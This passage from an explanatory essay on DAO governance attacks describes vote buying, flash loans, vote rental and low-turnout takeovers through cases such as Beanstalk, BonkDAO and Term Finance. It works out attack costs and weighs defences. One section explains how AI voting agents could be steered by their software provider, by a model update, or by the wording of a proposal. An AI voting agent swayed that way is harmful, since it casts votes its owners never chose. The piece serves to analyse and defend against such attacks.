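The link to a person, combined with a personhood check, would help wherever extra accounts bring extra influence. If someone had 50 agents voting from 50 accounts, the organisation could apply one cap to all of them, or give them one share of a common pool. For ordinary token votes, the link to the provider would probably be more useful. If 2,000 real holders used the same software, the register would show a bloc of 200,000 votes, and a detector would be less likely to mistake those holders for Sybils.

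A register can correctly list who owns an account without showing who controls it. At Idena, an operator could have registered hundreds of agents to real people who had never chosen how to vote. Asking each principal to confirm their instructions from time to time would make this scheme more expensive, although an operator could also pay people to confirm.

Some holders would also avoid registering, because undeclared software can vote through their main accounts and a named principal is easier to sue. A private register might reassure them if it proved to the voting contract that an entry existed without revealing the name. The organisation would then have to trust whoever ran the register, which would bring back the central authority that Douceur thought large networks needed.

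## Buying, borrowing and steering votes

Under one token, one vote, extra accounts bring no extra votes. So someone who wants to control a decision has to buy tokens, borrow them, rent votes from other holders or count on most holders not voting. Attackers have used all four methods against DAOs. Automatic voting adds a fifth, because an attacker may be able to steer the software that votes for other people.

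### Buying enough tokens

Build Finance, a DAO formed in 2020 to fund new blockchain projects, lost its treasury to a single member in February 2022. The member accumulated enough BUILD tokens to propose taking over the power to issue new ones. The first proposal failed, but a second passed. The member then created more than a billion tokens, sold off the DAO's holdings and made about 160 ether, worth some $470,000.

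EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) reports a similar takeover of a lending service in October 2026. An attacker gained control through a last-minute vote and later created 25 million governance tokens, according to the blockchain researcher Spreek. About $1 million in collateral then left the service.

BonkDAO, which managed a treasury for holders of the cryptocurrency BONK, lost far more in July 2026. According to the security firm Halborn, the proposal was described as a reward for people who voted yes, but its code sent 4.43 trillion BONK to the attacker. Rekt's *BonkDAO* reports that the attacker spent about $4.4 million on tokens and borrowed more. The vote closed with 882.4 billion tokens in favour and 0.7 billion against, just above the quorum of 880 billion. The treasury had no timelock, so tokens worth about $19.3 million left it at once. An hour later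 the attacker began selling the tokens used to win the vote.

QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) points out that BonkDAO's quorum cost less than its treasury was worth. Both were in BONK, and the treasury held five times as many tokens as the quorum required, so buying the vote would have paid off at almost any BONK price. The example organisation has the same weakness, with a quorum worth $1.5 million and a treasury worth $2 million.

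BonkDAO also counted tokens that the attacker bought four or five days after submitting the proposal. Recording balances when voting opened would have excluded those tokens, though the attacker could have bought them earlier.

Votes can be very cheap in neglected projects. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an attacker put $1.08 million at risk at Moonwell, a lending service, by buying about $1,800 worth of tokens and backing a harmful proposal. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes an attacker who took control of two applications holding $9.5 million by spending $20,200 on the tokens of Neutron, a blockchain no longer under active development. The attacker took $1.8 million before the operators of Neutron and a connected network, Cosmos Hub, paused both.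 Cosmos Hub stayed paused for about 24 hours, which also blocked other users' transactions.

### Borrowing votes

A flash loan is a loan that the borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the whole transaction fails, so the lender needs no collateral and can lend very large sums to anyone.

On 17 April 2022 someone used about $1 billion in flash loans to attack Beanstalk, which issued a currency meant to hold its value at one dollar. The attacker deposited the money, received more than the two-thirds of votes needed for an emergency decision, passed a proposal that emptied the project's reserves, and repaid the loans. The Block puts the loss at about $182 million. The attacker kept roughly $76 million of it. Beanstalk required a day's wait between an emergency proposal and its execution, but it counted votes by current deposits, so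 the attacker could submit the proposal, wait a day, and only then borrow the money.

Recording token balances early stops this attack, because someone who borrows and repays tokens in one transaction doesn't hold them when balances are recorded. It doesn't stop a longer loan that covers that moment.

Suppose holders in the example organisation cast 100,000 votes against a proposal to send the whole treasury to one account. The attacker needs 100,001 votes. Borrowing that many tokens at $10 each for seven days, at 20 per cent interest a year, costs

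100,001 × $10 × 0.20 × 7/365 ≈ $3,840

The opponents' votes make this cheaper because they count towards the quorum of 150,000. If the opponents had not voted, the attacker would have needed 150,000 tokens and paid about $5,750.

The cost also depends on how long the organisation makes voters keep their tokens. If it records balances only once, a borrower can return the tokens soon afterwards.

| How long the attacker must hold 100,001 tokens | Interest |
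|---|---|
| One hour, around the time of the record | $23 |
| The seven-day vote | $3,840 |
| The seven-day vote and a three-day timelock | $5,480 |

None of these sums would deter someone who hoped to take $2 million. If the attacker risked only the interest, the attack would be profitable on average even with a one-in-500 chance of success.

Collateral is a bigger obstacle. A lender that requires $1.50 of collateral per dollar lent would hold $1.5 million against $1 million of tokens until the borrower returned them. The attacker would also need a tenth of the organisation's tokens to be available to borrow, and borrowing that many would probably raise the interest rate.

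Price risk affects buyers more than borrowers. Someone who bought the 100,001 tokens would lose about $300,000 if the price fell by 30 per cent after the theft. A borrower owes the same number of tokens whatever their price, so a price change matters little while the borrower still holds them. It matters more if the tokens are locked, because a sharp rise could let the lender seize the collateral before the borrower can return the tokens.

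A timelock adds little to the interest an attacker pays on borrowed tokens, but it gives other people time to cancel the decision. This can reduce the attacker's chance of success to almost nothing, provided someone notices the theft and has the power to stop it.

### A small group at low turnout

In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a large holder known as Humpy, asked the lending service Compound for 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million. The request, Proposal 289, is described on Tally as a one-year investment that would earn income for COMP holders. It passed over a weekend by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. The winning votes represented about 7 per cent of all COMP, and only 57 accounts voted in total, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*.

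Whether this was capture depends on what the group would have done with the tokens. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, linked several proposals for the group's product to accounts that had been buying COMP. The grant was ten times the margin of victory, and Unchained notes that, by some estimates, it would have given Humpy enough COMP to influence later votes.

Opponents responded with Proposal 290, which would have let a group of community signers cancel a decision during the timelock. The Golden Boys then gave up their grant in return for a similar product under the DAO's control. CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024) reported that COMP's price rose 5.6 per cent on the news. The delay before execution mattered here mainly because it gave both sides time to bargain.

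Term Finance, another lending service, also had a delay, but the delay failed in August 2026. Depositors in six of its investment funds had seven days to veto managers' changes. To vote, they had to convert their shares into voting tokens, and Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover* found that almost nobody had. One fund had a single voter, with a twentieth of a share, and the other five had no voters.

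An attacker put 0.5 ether, worth about $1,200, into the first fund and got 91 per cent of its votes. The attacker spent another $25 to gain control of the other five. Nexus Mutual, which sells cover against such takeovers, puts the cost at less than $30, but that excludes the ether. The attacker then passed proposals presented as vetoes of managers' changes. The first proposal to take effect cut the seven-day delay to zero and moved money out in the same transaction. The total loss was $8.47 million.

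Depositors began converting their shares more than an hour after the money was gone. They still pushed the attacker below half of the votes in two funds and saved some of the remaining investments. If they had registered a week earlier, the attack would have been far more expensive to carry out.

### Renting votes

LobbyFi is a marketplace where token holders rent out their votes. In 2025 someone paid it 5 ether, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in an election for a committee that oversees one of the Arbitrum DAO's companies. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, so the buyer paid roughly 0.15 per cent of their value. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *DAO Discussion*, LobbyFi had estimated that a winning candidate would be paid about 66 ether.

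Recording balances early does not stop a delegate from selling votes. LobbyFi already held the votes as a delegate when Arbitrum recorded them, so it could sell them while voting was open. One participant in the discussion objected that ordinary holders had no comparable way to add to their votes by then.

The votes went to a candidate called CupOJoseph, who had not asked for them. They lifted CupOJoseph into the top five, but only the top three won seats. LobbyFi had published the sale, and other delegates responded by moving their votes to rival candidates. Event Horizon kept its own pool out of the election to avoid controversy.

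The Arbitrum Foundation argued that vote buying undermines the purpose of a DAO, and suggested leaving bought votes out of Snapshot totals. Most delegates who replied opposed a ban because it would drive the trade into private deals. They have a point, since they could react only because the sale was public. Some also saw little difference between buying a token to vote and renting one. But a buyer bears part of the loss if the decision harms the DAO, while someone who rents votes for a week does not.

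Another participant in *DAO Discussion* suggested capping the votes that one holder could give to a single candidate. A cap of 10 million would have forced LobbyFi to spread its votes across candidates, but a holder with several accounts could probably get around the cap.

### Judging a question with money on it

UMA's token holders settle disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket, and nothing prevents them from betting too. In March 2025 they ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with Donald Trump, although the two governments had not signed one. People had traded about $7 million on the question. One large holder reportedly cast some 5 million votes, about a quarter of the total, through three accounts.

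Polymarket said the ruling contradicted its guidance to bettors, but it gave no refunds because it didn't consider this a market failure. Critics accused the large holder of voting to win a bet, though a quarter of the votes was not enough to decide the result alone. Others replied that UMA's biggest voters don't use Polymarket and had voted with the expected majority because UMA penalises those who end up in the minority. The voting record can't settle the dispute, because a voter can bet from a different account.

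UMA keeps votes secret until voting closes, but that didn't prevent the ruling. It later restricted who could submit answers to a list of approved proposers, but left the same token holders in charge of disputes. A rule against voting on one's own bets would need some way to find out who had bet.

### Steering the voting software

An attacker who can predict how other people's software will vote may not need any tokens. Suppose 2,000 small holders in the example organisation use the standing rule described earlier, which approves payments of up to $2,000 to suppliers the agent has paid for at least a year. A supplier who qualifies could charge $2,000 for data worth $500 and get the holders' 200,000 votes for free, while borrowing that many votes for a week would cost about $7,670.

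The rule's $5,000 weekly limit keeps the damage small, even if the supplier splits a larger bill. Keeping the rule secret would help much less, because anyone could work out most of its conditions by comparing the public votes with past payments.

The software's provider has more power than any supplier, because it can rewrite the rule and switch all 200,000 votes at once. Someone who bribed the provider or broke into its systems would gain the same power. At the price paid in the Arbitrum election, the votes would sell for about $3,000. A provider would normally lose far more than that in customers if anyone found out, but a failing one might be tempted. The owner of the tokens at LobbyFi chose to rent out the votes, whereas the 2,000 holders here would not know about the sale or receive any of the money.

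If the software uses a language model, the company that supplies the model can shift votes without meaning to. Suppose an update makes the model slightly more willing to approve contracts with vague terms. Agents from several providers could start voting for them on the same day, even though no holder had changed their instructions. The supplier might not know that anyone was using its model to vote.

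A provider can reduce this risk by staying on one version of the model and testing any replacement on past proposals. This is easier if the provider can download the model and run it itself, since suppliers eventually withdraw old versions of the models they host. The text of a proposal can also sway a language model, so even an unchanged model may not vote as its owner expects.

### Software that makes capture harder

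Automatic voting can also make an attack more expensive by increasing turnout. In an example from Fábrega and colleagues, half of all tokens vote, the largest holders oppose a proposal, and the other voters favour it by two to one. The largest holders can defeat it with 12.6 per cent of all tokens. If every token voted and opinion divided in the same way, they would need just over 25 per cent.

The extra votes help only if they go against the attacker. In the borrowing example, if the 2,000 holders' software rejects any proposal to transfer the whole treasury, opposition rises from 100,000 votes to 300,000. The attacker's interest payment rises only to about $11,500, but the attacker needs 30 per cent of all tokens and about $4.5 million in collateral, more than twice the value of the treasury.

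If the software casts no vote on unfamiliar proposals, the attack costs the same as before. It would be worth making an exception for very large transfers. The software could vote against any transfer of more than a tenth of the treasury unless its owner told it otherwise.

Software can also check whether a proposal's code matches its description. ChainSecurity, a firm that audits smart contracts, built a tool that translates the code of Compound's proposals into readable actions, including details that Tally doesn't show. A voting agent could use such a tool to flag any payment missing from the description. At BonkDAO, it would have found a transfer of the treasury in a proposal described as rewarding voters. It would also have found that Term's supposed veto contained an instruction to abolish the delay.

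A proposal can pass this check and still be harmful. Compound's Proposal 289 openly asked for 499,000 tokens, and the dispute was about who would control them. Code that calls an unfamiliar contract is also harder to judge, because the check has to cover that contract too. AI may help, but Allen and colleagues found that AI methods for detecting fraudulent or faulty contracts work best in controlled settings with plenty of training data, which a new kind of attack doesn't provide.

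Monitoring software can help without voting. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Binance's systems flagged a proposal that seemed designed to give access to a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million. Fewer than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect, and Binance says it helped stop it. BonkDAO's proposal was public for six days, so a similar alert could have reached its members in time to vote.

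### Who gains power from each defence

Most defences against capture work by giving some people more power than a plain token vote would.

| Defence | What it makes harder | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | Checking that a bribed voter complied | Holders under pressure, and delegates whose followers can't see their votes |
| Security council with a veto | Carrying out a harmful decision | Council members, and anyone who can appoint or remove them |
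| Locked tokens | Voting with briefly borrowed tokens | Holders who can afford to wait, including founders |
| Advance notice of rule changes | Changing the rules to win a particular vote | Members who read the notices, and anyone who benefits from the old rules |

Bribery is easier in DAOs than in political elections because votes are usually public. Fábrega and colleagues note that a smart contract can check how someone voted and pay the bribe automatically. A secret ballot prevents that check, but it can't stop holders from handing over control of their votes. Snapshot hid individual votes in the Arbitrum election, so CupOJoseph couldn't confirm that LobbyFi had cast the 19.3 million votes as promised, but the buyer had still paid for them.

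Secrecy also makes a voting agent harder to supervise, because its owner can't check whether it followed instructions if its votes are hidden from everyone. An organisation could publish delegates' votes and keep secret the votes that holders cast themselves, but delegates would still be open to bribes and pressure.

A security council can act after a vote has gone wrong. Arbitrum's has 12 members, nine of whom can together make emergency changes, and it can stop a technical upgrade during an eight-day timelock. But token holders elect the council, so an attacker can try to buy seats on it. blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security* describes how the firm, which studies attacks on DAOs, tested this in a later election. It bought votes for itself through LobbyFi for 1.4 ether and announced the purchase. Delegates who still had votes left pushed it out of the winning places.

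The test showed that delegates could respond to an announced attack, but it gives less assurance about a secret one. Critics objected that blockful had endangered a real election to make its point, and that even a winner who promised to resign would have disrupted the council's work. Afterwards, blockful estimated that a guaranteed seat would cost about 30 million ARB, or $8.5 million. It also warned that Binance held more than 800 million ARB and could vote to remove council members.

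The council's powers determine how much an attacker can gain by taking it over. In April 2026, an attacker seized the administrative powers of the security council at Drift, a financial service on the Solana blockchain, and stole about $280 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). A council that can only cancel decisions is a less attractive target, because someone who captured it could block repairs or a vote to restrain an AI agent but couldn't pay themselves from the treasury.

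Locking tokens until a decision takes effect exposes voters to its consequences and rules out the one-hour loan in the table above. It also discourages people who may need their money from voting. At Term, depositors only had to convert their shares before voting, and even that left almost nobody registered. If a lock reduced turnout in the same way, an attacker would need fewer votes, so an attack could be cheaper even though each borrowed vote would cost more.

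Advance notice matters most when a rule change would decide a vote already in dispute. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, describes a controversial plan to close a lending project in October 2026. The plan passed on the second attempt, after the project cut its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth about $26,000. Closing a failing project may be reasonable, and a quorum nobody can reach would keep it open indefinitely. An organisation in that position could announce a lower quorum weeks ahead and apply it only to new proposals, so that nobody could use it to pass one that had just failed.

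Voting software needs the same protection. A provider could publish each new rule two weeks before using it, along with a list of past proposals on which it would have changed the software's vote. Holders who don't read the notices could have their software keep the old rule until they approve the new one. This would stop the provider from switching 200,000 votes overnight, but also from quickly fixing a faulty rule for holders who never reply.
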